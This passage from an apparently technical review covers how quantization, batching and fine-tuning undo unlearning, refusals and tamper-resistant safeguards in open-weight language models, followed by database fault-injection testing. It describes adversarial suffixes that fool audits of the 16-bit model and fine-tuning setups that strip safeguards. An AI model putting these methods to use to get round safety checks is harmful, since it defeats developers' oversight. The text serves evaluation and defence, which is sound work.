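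However, their results for ordinary unlearning do not reproduce the failure they set out to fix. On the same benchmark and with the same simple rounding, 4-bit quantization mostly left memorization unchanged or reduced it. With NPO and the drift penalty, the memorization score on the novels fell from 51.4 to 38.7, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw it rise from 12.4 to 70.9. Abitante and colleagues' unlearning had removed much less of the text before quantization, so quantization had less to bring back.

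Mishra and Mehreen train the model so that its outputs on the unwanted text differ from the original model's by at least a set margin. They report that the forgetting then survives rounding the weights to 4 bits. They also argue that the margin guarantees weight changes large enough to survive this rounding, but this does not follow, because thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output.

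The exact 4-bit format also matters. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) taught a model facts about 200 fictional authors, then applied several unlearning methods, through adapters, to make it forget 40 of them. Simulated rounding of the adapter to 4 bits raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from 2.8 to 26.2 percent for gradient ascent. But merging the adapter into the model and using standard software to quantize the result to NF4, a 4-bit format, lowered accuracy from 7.0 to 1.4 percent. The same software's 8-bit format raised it to 11.0 percent, the reverse of the usual pattern.

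Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless in their simulation, because every method scored zero on the facts it was meant to forget. But the simulated rounding probably damaged the models' answers in general, since even a model that had barely forgotten anything fell from 63.6 percent accuracy to zero.

They give a reason to expect a trade-off between making forgetting last and preserving the model's other abilities. Suppose unlearning must raise the model's error on the unwanted text by M, while moving the weights a distance of at most ρ to protect everything else. The error must then rise at an average rate of at least M/ρ between the original and final weights. Where the rise is steep, a small displacement of the weights, such as one caused by rounding, can change the error substantially. The displacement could restore the knowledge, or it could suppress it further,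 as may have happened with NF4.

Khan and Sohel's own method trains with simulated rounding. Accuracy on the forgotten facts stayed at about 4 percent in every format, but accuracy on facts the model should have retained was only 4.5 percent, compared with 51 to 54 percent for the methods whose unlearning had failed at 4 bits.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports better results with a method that still worked after 4-bit quantization on both MUSE datasets. The method scored 0.9 for reproducing the novels, compared with 94.0 for the quantized original model, and 5.8 for the news articles, compared with 46.4.

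*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) avoids the rounding problem by changing the model's activations as it runs and leaving its weights alone. In five of six settings, its overall scores at 4 and 8 bits differed by at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale. But the knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the change. The method therefore suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

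### Refusals after quantization

Safety training also adjusts a model's weights, so quantization might weaken refusals. A developer might hope to detect this from a drop in answer quality, without running safety tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this approach on 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights.

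Kadadekar called a combination a "hidden danger" if the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points. Nine combinations met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed the quality limit. In these ten, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 points. The 68-point fall occurred in a Llama model with 1 billion weights after GPTQ quantization, even though its quality score, which measures similarity to reference answers, rose by 8.5 points.

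The table groups the 45 quantized combinations by format. The first six are GGUF formats, which are popular for running models on personal computers. The number after the Q in each name is the approximate number of bits. The last column uses refusal labels from a language-model judge.

| Format | Models tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
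| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store weights in about 4 bits, but only AWQ and GPTQ produced large losses. A safety report that specifies only "4-bit" therefore omits an important detail, the quantization format. The count of hidden dangers also depends on how the evaluator scores refusals. For the one in Q3_K_S, the study's direct measure fell 13.6 points, but the judge's labels changed by at most 8.2 points.

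Kadadekar also compared every quality measure with every safety measure, for 36 pairs. In each pair, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. Each correlation uses fewer than ten formats, so chance may explain many of the differences. The hidden dangers are stronger evidence against the shortcut, because a quality check would have approved those models.

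The internal direction that researchers associate with refusal was also little help in identifying dangerous models, because it stayed almost the same in every quantized model examined, including those that had stopped refusing. The wording of refusals was a more useful sign, because it became more varied in the dangerous models. An index based on wording flagged all ten dangerous models and cleared 23 of the 45 combinations, but Kadadekar tuned it on the same data, so it needs testing on other models.

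Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, try to preserve safety during quantization itself. Standard methods aim to keep the quantized model's output close to the original's. Wee and colleagues also push it away from the output of the model before safety training, by minimizing

KL(p_safe ‖ p_quantized) − α · KL(p_raw ‖ p_quantized)

KL measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The probabilities p_safe come from the safety-trained model and p_raw from the model before that training, and α sets the strength of the push. The first term covers only the most likely words, and the second only the words whose probabilities safety training changed most. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 60.1 on a multiple-choice safety test, compared with 58.0 for the standard objective that was best at predicting ordinary text and 62.6 for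 the unquantized model. These differences are modest, and the test measures whether a model knows the right answers to safety questions, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found in *Jagged Robustness* that quantization affected some kinds of safety more than others. They gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, 300 prompts from each of several benchmarks.

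| Measure | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | Simple 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complied with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Followed explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Handled ordinary user requests well | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

The 11-point rise in deception at 4 bits is unlikely to be due to chance. Unsafe compliance rose by only 13 of 300 prompts, which is weaker evidence on its own. But in a separate test with 426 prompts and a different judge, compliance rose from 35.9 to 44.1 percent. AWQ, which caused large losses in Kadadekar's study, slightly reduced unsafe compliance here. This fits earlier research that *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews, in which quantization sometimes strengthened refusals.

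A test can exaggerate the damage if it treats every answer that isn't a refusal as unsafe, because some of those answers are incoherent and hardly dangerous. At 4 bits, the unsafe compliance of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 56.7 to 77.6 percent, but its share of incoherent, repetitive answers also rose, from 3 to 42 percent. When asked for an insult, the model got stuck repeating the word "insinuating".

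Attackers can also exploit the gap between formats. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a short piece of text that, when added to a harmful request, would make the 4-bit model comply and the 16-bit model refuse. On new requests, the text they found widened the difference in compliance from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mainly by making the 16-bit model refuse more often. An auditor who tested only the 16-bit model might conclude that the added text made the model safer.

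Larger models may tolerate quantization better. *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared two sizes of Llama 2 before and after quantizing the weights to 4 bits and the activations to 8. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Prompt set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | 28.1% | 32.5% |
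| Llama 2 7B | Malicious Instruct | 25.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | AdvBench | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | Malicious Instruct | 21.0% | 19.0% |

Two models and changes of a few points cannot establish a rule. Kadadekar's figures also suggest that smaller models lose more. The largest losses were in models with 1 to 3 billion weights, while a 7-billion-weight Mistral model lost 12 to 16 points under AWQ and GPTQ. But none of these studies of refusals tested a model with more than 13 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about the much larger models that AI companies serve.

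### The same request in a different batch

A model served in 16 bits can still give different answers to the same prompt depending on how many requests the server handles at once. As with image classifiers, the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how the results are rounded. With randomness turned off, a language model always picks the token with the highest score. If the first word of a refusal and the first word of a helpful answer have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from that word.

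*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of this effect, each comparing the model's answers to the same prompts under different serving conditions. The safety prompts include harmful requests and questions about bias, and the control prompts are knowledge and reasoning questions. If batching changes answers to safety prompts and control prompts equally often, it is causing general instability rather than specifically weakening safety.

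In the first study, which used three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, changing the batch size changed 0.51 percent of the safety labels but only 0.14 percent of the labels on control questions. Kadadekar then read 63 answers whose labels had changed and found a real change in behavior in only 17. In most of the others, the automatic scorer had mislabeled a reworded refusal or made some other mistake. The corrected rate for safety labels was about 0.16 percent, close to the uncorrected rate for control questions. This figure is approximate because only one person reviewed the answers.

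The second study covered 15 models and found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than ability. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as control labels. The rate varied from 0 to 2.39 percent between models, and the type of safety training did not explain the variation. How often batching changed a model's wording predicted the rate better (a correlation of 0.91), and a developer can measure this without any safety labels. Of the changes in refusal, 159 were from complying to refusing and 81 were from refusing to complying. The scoring was automatic, so these rates may also be too high.

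A third study tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate in the first study. Of the 31 changes it found, 28 were toward unsafe answers. Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22 percent of cases, so the question remains open.

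The fourth study tested the cause directly by rerunning, on one type of GPU, 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first study. With the standard version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, the labels changed for 22 of the prompts. Kadadekar then switched on batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. None of the 55 labels changed, and the answers were identical word for word. Changes in arithmetic therefore caused the 22 label changes, at least with this software and hardware.

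### When a false assumption does little harm

Evaluators who test one request at a time assume that batching does not affect refusals. On ordinary servers it does, but the effect was very small for most of the models Kadadekar tested. Although quantization and batching both change how a model rounds numbers, some 4-bit formats removed more than half of a model's refusals, while batching changed about one safety label in 600.

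Whether that small rate matters depends on the guarantee. A change of 0.16 percentage points barely affects a developer's claim that a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests, but a single flip disproves a claim that the model will always refuse a particular request. Someone who can send the same request many times may also eventually get a batch in which the model complies.

Kadadekar recommends testing the number format first, then the batch size, using the same model and software as the live service. Instead of testing for batch effects, a service can use batch-invariant kernels, which keep batch size from changing the model's output. These kernels do not help with quantization, because a 4-bit model can give the same unsafe answer in every batch.

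## Open-weight safeguards tested under one fine-tuning setup

A company that runs its own model can serve it in the number format and batch size it tested, but a developer that publishes the weights gives up this control. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, anyone can download an open-weight model, switch off the filters that came with it and use it unobserved, and the developer cannot recall the copies. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month.

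Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A setting called the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. Businesses fine-tune models to suit their own work, but a few steps on harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

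Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that are part of the weights and survive fine-tuning. RepNoise and TAR, both from 2024, show how much the evidence for such a safeguard can depend on the details of the test.

### How RepNoise and TAR work

RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues introduced, scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful material. Its training minimizes

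L_retain − α · L_harmful + β · L_noise

Here L_retain is the model's error on ordinary text, L_harmful is its error on harmful answers, and L_noise measures how far its activations on harmful material are from random noise. The constants α and β weight the terms. Training keeps L_retain low, raises L_harmful, and makes those activations look like noise at every layer. This should leave little harmful knowledge for later fine-tuning to recover.

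TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It begins with an ordinary unlearning method and then trains the model against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. With θ for the weights, it minimizes

λ₁ · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The first term covers the weights after each simulated attack and is low when the attacked model is very unsure what comes next in hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried rewarding large errors instead of uncertainty. The attacker's error then rose sharply for the first few steps but was low afterwards, so they chose uncertainty.

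### What the original tests covered

After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, a model protected by RepNoise still refused more than 90 percent of harmful test questions. The main tests used three learning rates, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that higher rates could break the defense.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR mainly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. Random guessing scores 25 percent. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5 percent. The model with TAR averaged 35.2 percent across 26 fine-tuning attacks, while models with four other defenses averaged 61 to 66 percent. The attacks differed in data, learning rate, batch size and other settings, and ran for 500 steps by default. In an earlier version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance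 to up to 5,000 steps, but they now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

Each guarantee was therefore that fine-tuning does not restore the harmful behavior within a certain number of steps under the settings tested.

### Repeating the tests with small changes

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated these evaluations on the released models, mostly using the kinds of attack the original researchers claimed their safeguards could resist.

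They first changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the fine-tuning examples. As in private training, the effect depended on whether the software shuffled the data. RepNoise's code didn't shuffle it, so every run gave the same result. TAR's code shuffled the data, but a later step could undo the shuffling or override the chosen seed.

Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run against RepNoise was almost as harmful as the same attack on an undefended model. They also repeated three attacks from the original TAR paper, which had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. In the new tests, each attack raised accuracy above 60 percent in its best run.

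The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate but unrepresentative. If an attack works with one seed in five, a single test will miss it 80 percent of the time, but an attacker who tries five seeds has a 67 percent chance of success.

Changing the training software also weakened both defenses. With a widely used Hugging Face trainer, attacks on RepNoise were as successful as attacks on the unprotected model. The 2025 version of Qi and colleagues' paper reports that the original trainer mistakenly taught the model to predict the questions and padding as well as the harmful answers. The new runs also sampled the model's answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely word, so the trainer may not explain the whole difference.

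In two of the attacks that TAR sometimes resisted, the error spiked in the first few steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model. They changed only the learning-rate schedule of one original attack, and the new version avoided the spike and recovered most of the hazardous knowledge in every run. TAR may therefore have depended on the same early disruption that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried not to rely on.

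The first public version of TAR could be bypassed without fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the biology questions was near 25 percent in the standard test, which uses only the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, accuracy exceeded 45 percent. A second version fixed this, but it often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. It scored 4.8 percent on math word problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model. On a general safety test, it complied with 32.2 percent of harmful requests, up from 22.2 percent.

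Finally, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data. Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on material it was supposed to retain restored much of its accuracy on the biology questions. Harmless examples cannot teach a model hazardous facts, so the defenses must have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, as with the knowledge of novels that returned after 4-bit quantization.

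Averaging results across attacks can also hide a serious weakness, since an attacker needs only one method that works. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that TAR largely failed when the attacker trained a small adapter instead of all the weights. But only 2 of the 28 attacks in the earlier version of their paper used adapters, so these failures had little effect on the average.

### TamperBench searches for the worst settings

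Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made this search for weak points systematic in *TAMPERBENCH*. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless data to directly changing the model's activations. Software tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. The researchers reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10 percent. Without this limit, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model too damaged to be useful.

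The harmfulness score measures, from 0 to 1, how useful a model's answers are for harmful requests. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended. But it scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

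Hossain and colleagues write that developers often claim their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have found resistance to only several hundred. They cite Casper and colleagues, whose paper compares thousands of examples, not steps, with hundreds of steps. The number of steps depends on the batch size. RepNoise's 10,000 examples amount to 2,500 steps in batches of four, but would be only about 156 in batches of 64. The gap is real in some cases, such as TAR's original claim of 5,000 steps, but a comparison needs the same unit on both sides.

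### Keeping the setup and training for longer

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens when the attacker keeps the same data and settings but trains for longer. They applied six defenses to four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each run made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. RepNoise and TAR were not among the six defenses.

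In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale, though the smallest increase was only 0.022. The results for Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate are more striking, because the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost as harmful as the undefended one at 0.528.

The table shows how much the outcome varied at the highest learning rate. Capability is the average accuracy on four general tests.

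| Defense and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout, but it reduced the model's capability, which was 0.664 without the defense. On Qwen3, the attack weakened VAA but also destroyed much of the model's capability, so an attacker might not consider it a success.

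Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defenses delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it, though even "delay" may overstate their effect. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. Each run used only one seed, so individual results are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 72 runs.

### Why the training budget is different

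An evaluator can try many seeds, trainers and schedules before release and report the worst result. Training length is harder to cover because it has no natural maximum, so an attacker can try 2,000 steps against a defense that withstood 1,000.

The problem is worse because the developer must choose a defense before publishing the weights, and the attacker chooses a training budget afterwards. PBFT can double its timeout when the network is slower than expected, and a company facing adaptive prompt injections can update its defenses, but a developer cannot strengthen a model that other people have already downloaded.

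Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 defenses and found that each is designed to protect against only limited tampering, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. Continued training can push the model past that limit.

The attacker's budget has an economic ceiling. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original model's training cost, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. A defense that withstood attacks up to that ceiling would be nearly as good as a permanent one, but present defenses fall far short of it. According to Casper and colleagues, even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

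### The value of a temporary safeguard

Defenders can reply that a safeguard does not have to last forever. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make tampering sufficiently burdensome. Safes come with a similarly limited guarantee. As Qi and colleagues point out, a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers still find the rating useful, even though a burglar might bring better tools or stay longer.

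Some evidence supports this view. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Tuning the settings of a defense called Booster against this attack lowered harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version they tested still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

But the comparison with safes is imperfect, because one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone, whereas each burglar has to break into each safe. The cost of removing safeguards therefore has to deter the most determined attacker, not the average one. An online essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 fine-tuning steps on a fairly small model cost about $200. Larger models cost more per step, but the essay's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number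 of steps needed changes with model size. Collecting harmful training data might be a bigger obstacle than computing costs, though Casper and colleagues consider this uncertain too.

Filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data may make harmful fine-tuning even harder, since fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge that a model never had. Casper estimates that filtering improves resistance about tenfold. It works less well for general behavior such as refusing harmful requests, and a model can still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt.

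A temporary safeguard may be most useful when no one is attacking the model. Businesses that fine-tune a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals by accident, and they have no reason to keep trying until the safeguard fails. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B's average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning was 0.35 without a defense called CRL and 0.26 with it. Under malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

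## What fault injection finds in databases and verified systems

Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in RepNoise and TAR by changing conditions that the original tests had held fixed. Database engineers do something similar with fault injection. They deliberately cause delays, crashes, clock errors or lost messages during a test and check whether the system still does what its vendor claims.

### How a Jepsen test runs

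Jepsen, the tool that both sides of the Redlock dispute mentioned, is an open-source software library. A consultancy of the same name uses it to test databases and publishes the results. A test has five steps:

1. A control computer logs into the machines that will run the database, typically five, and installs it.
2. It starts several clients, each of which performs one operation at a time. A generator supplies random operations, such as reading a value or adding a number to a list.
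3. Meanwhile, a process called the nemesis causes faults. It might cut the network between two groups of machines, kill a program or change a clock.
4. Jepsen records when each operation started and ended and what the database returned. This record is called the history.
5. A checker searches the history for results that the database's consistency model rules out. A consistency model defines which results are acceptable when many clients use the database at once.

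The checker needs each operation's start and end times because operations can overlap. If a read begins while a write is still in progress, the read may correctly return either the old value or the new one. If the read begins after the write has succeeded, returning the old value is an error under the strictest consistency models.

In one test of etcd, a client tried to add the numbers 11 and 12 to a list, and etcd reported that the transaction had failed. Another client read the list and found 12 in it. No successful transaction had added that number, so etcd had exposed a write from the transaction it reported as failed.

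The test setup can hide a fault. According to Jepsen's documentation, containers, a lightweight substitute for separate machines, have no real clocks of their own, so tests that use them generally can't include clock errors. An engineer who tested Redlock in containers would have left out clock errors, one of the conditions that Kleppmann and antirez were arguing about.

### Committed transactions that disappeared

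MariaDB Galera Cluster keeps copies of a database on several machines. It sends each transaction to all of them before telling the client that the transaction has committed, so a user might expect a committed transaction to survive almost any crash. Jepsen (2026) tested versions 12.1.2 to 12.2.2 and found that it might not. With three machines, a loss could happen like this:

- A client sends a payment, and all three machines receive it.
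- The cluster tells the client that the payment has committed, although the machines hold it only in memory.
- All three machines crash before any of them writes the payment to disk.
- The machines restart from their disks, and the payment is gone.

The cause was the recommended settings, which let the cluster confirm a transaction before writing it to disk. With those settings, the guarantee depends on the machines not all crashing within a short time. That assumption is reasonable if crashes are independent, but machines in one data center may lose power together.

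Another setting makes each machine write to disk first. This greatly reduced the losses but did not end them, according to the MariaDB bug report *Galera - Write loss with process crashes and network partitions*. In one test with both crashes and network failures, the cluster lost about 19 seconds of writes across four rows. The bug was rated critical and was still unresolved in June 2026.

Jepsen also found that Galera could lose updates even when every machine and connection was working. In a lost update, one transaction overwrites another's change without having seen it. For example, if two clients each read a balance of $100 and add $10, the final balance might be $110 instead of $120. MariaDB claimed a level of isolation between transactions that rules this out. Because the claim was precise, Jepsen could detect the error by checking the history against it.

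NATS, a system for passing messages between programs, relied on a similar assumption about crashes. By default, it wrote data to disk only every two minutes. In December 2025, Jepsen reported that a single power failure, combined with a paused process or a network failure, could make it lose messages it had already confirmed. Its developers kept the default but documented it.

These reports show that a failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The nemesis causes far more faults in a few minutes than would occur in most clusters in months.

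### Replaying a rare failure

Jepsen runs real programs on real machines, so no two tests are exactly alike. If a failure depends on three messages arriving in an unusual order, an engineer may see it once and never reproduce it.

The developers of FoundationDB, a database used at Apple and Snowflake, avoided this problem through deterministic simulation testing, building a simulator before the database itself. *FoundationDB*, their paper in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that unexpected failures and message orders can expose "implicit assumptions that break in reality" and are extremely hard to reproduce.

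The simulator runs a whole cluster, including its network, disks and machines, inside one process on one computer. The order of events in an ordinary cluster depends on the operating systems, the network and the hardware, but in the simulator one random number generator determines everything that would otherwise vary, such as which message arrives next and which machine crashes. Starting the generator from the same number, called a seed, always produces the same events in the same order. One of the engineers, quoted by Willison (2024), recalled that this gave the team "infinity 'tries'" at understanding even the rarest bug. They could add logging and run the same failure again.

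A bug that appears in one run out of 100,000 should turn up about once every three nights if 30,000 simulations run each night, and the seed from the failing run will then reproduce it every time. The seed works only with the same version of the code, so the developers of TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, save the code version along with the seed.

FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* reports that tens of thousands of simulations run every night, each covering about ten times as much simulated time as it takes to run. In one test, the keys form a ring in which each points to the next. Transactions rearrange the ring in ways that should keep it intact, so if it breaks, the database must have mixed up some transactions.

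The engineers also competed to design failures that would expose the hardest bugs. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", picks some machines at random, stops their network connections one by one over a few seconds, and then restores them one by one in a random order. Each step is ordinary, but for a while every machine has a different view of which others are reachable.

The developers estimate that they have run the equivalent of a trillion CPU-hours of simulation. This figure accounts for both computing time and the higher rate of failures in simulation than in a real cluster.

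TigerBeetle offers a better check on simulation, because its developers use simulation and Jepsen has also tested the database. In 2025 Jepsen found seven crashes, slow responses after a single machine failed, and requests that the software retried forever. It found only two safety errors, which were missing results for some complex queries and wrong timestamps in a debugging tool. That is a much better record than Galera's, but the two databases differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to simulation.

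A simulator can find only failures that its model of the network and disks allows, so FoundationDB's developers also test on physical hardware. Since December 2025, Jepsen has been able to generate its random choices from a fixed seed and run inside a commercial deterministic simulator.

### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

A proof covers every order of events that its model allows, not just the ones a test produces. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined how much protection this gives in practice. They studied three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs that the code met its specification. IronFleet and Verdi implement consensus protocols, and Chapar is a database that guarantees nobody sees an effect before its cause.

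The researchers read the code, ran it under injected faults and found 16 bugs. They sorted the bugs into those in the specification, the verification tools and the shim layer. The specification describes what the system should do, and the verification tools check the proof. The shim layer is the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system.

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer |
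|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. Others produced wrong answers. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the shim layer sent updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues broke the guarantee as follows:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
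2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers A's first update again, and a server applies it, changing "Request" back to "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key but "NA" under the first. C has seen the effect without its cause.

Verdi's shim layer contained similar mistakes about disks. It erased the old copy of its data before saving a new one, so a crash between the two steps lost both. Code generated from the proved part could also crash. If one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory, and the proof did not cover memory use.

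The tool bugs did not affect the running servers, but they could make a proof meaningless. IronFleet's download included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The program that managed the checks stopped reading the output before the crash message and reported that the code had passed. It would have reported the same for any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

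The specification bug in IronFleet is open to dispute. The specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the exactly-once guarantee by changing seven lines, and the altered code still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this property, and they added a comment to the code saying so. An engineer who assumed the usual definition could still have built a payment service that sometimes charged customers twice.

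Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three proved systems, despite looking for them specifically during more than eight months of work. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and every system had at least one protocol bug. The counts are not directly comparable, because the unproved systems are larger and have far more users to report problems. Still, distributed protocols are hard to implement, so finding no protocol bugs in the proved systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

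The interface code that contained the bugs was usually only a few hundred lines long, so testing it is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt disk writes, return false errors from the operating system, and check that the verifier rejects programs that should fail. The tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers designed them with these bugs in mind, so the tools would probably find a smaller share of new ones.

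Newer verified systems still rely on an unverified layer. *Shipwright* (Leung, Zeldovich and Kaashoek, 2025) proves both safety and liveness for a simplified version of PBFT that agrees on a single entry. The proof assumes that the unverified software handling the network, signatures and timeouts is correct.

Their work also shows that a proof can find bugs that random faults might miss. In an early version of their code, machines could reject each other's valid view-change messages forever, but only if the network dropped all messages of one type for several rounds, then all messages of another type for one round, and then recovered completely. A nemesis that cut connections at random would be unlikely to produce that sequence.

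Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026) argues that when programmers write ordinary software from a proved design, the proof applies only to the design, and the code's correctness depends on whether the programmers' assumptions hold. Antithesis sells simulation testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the shim-layer bugs support it.

### What a clean result leaves open

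Fault injection cannot prove that a system has no errors. Jepsen acknowledges this limit, and its tests of RethinkDB, another database, illustrate it. The first tests cut the network and paused processes, and found no violations. Like all Jepsen tests until then, they kept the same machines in the cluster. More aggressive tests, described in Jepsen's *RethinkDB 2.2.3 Reconfiguration* (2016), exposed an error in how the database managed cluster membership, which was already present in the version that had passed. The error could cause RethinkDB to lose updates, return outdated data and make tables unavailable.

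The test assumed fixed membership, as did nearly all the multi-agent evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined. More runs of the original test would not have removed this assumption; someone had to think of adding and removing machines.

The checker can also be wrong. In October 2026 Jepsen fixed what it called a major safety bug in one of its own transaction checks, caused by two errors in a software library. A checker also needs a correct specification. One of Chapar's test programs was meant to confirm that a photo was present whenever the post announcing it was visible, but it checked the post twice instead of checking the photo, so it could never fail.

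### Fault injection for language-model agents

Some of the software that agents depend on can undergo these tests unchanged. Orkes Conductor runs jobs with many steps and restarts them after a crash. In September 2026, Orkes announced that Conductor could also run AI agents. The following month, Jepsen reported three serious errors in it. After confirming that it had accepted a job, Conductor could abandon the job, lose all record of it, or mark it as completed without running it. If the job had been a safety review of an agent's next action, the last error would have recorded the review as completed when it had never taken place. Orkes has fixed all three errors.

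Testing the agent itself is harder, partly because its answers vary. A seed reproduces a FoundationDB failure because the simulator controls every source of variation. A company that uses a model through another company's service doesn't have that control. Kadadekar found that even the number of requests in a batch can change an answer. Running the model on one's own machines with a fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels would remove much of this variation.

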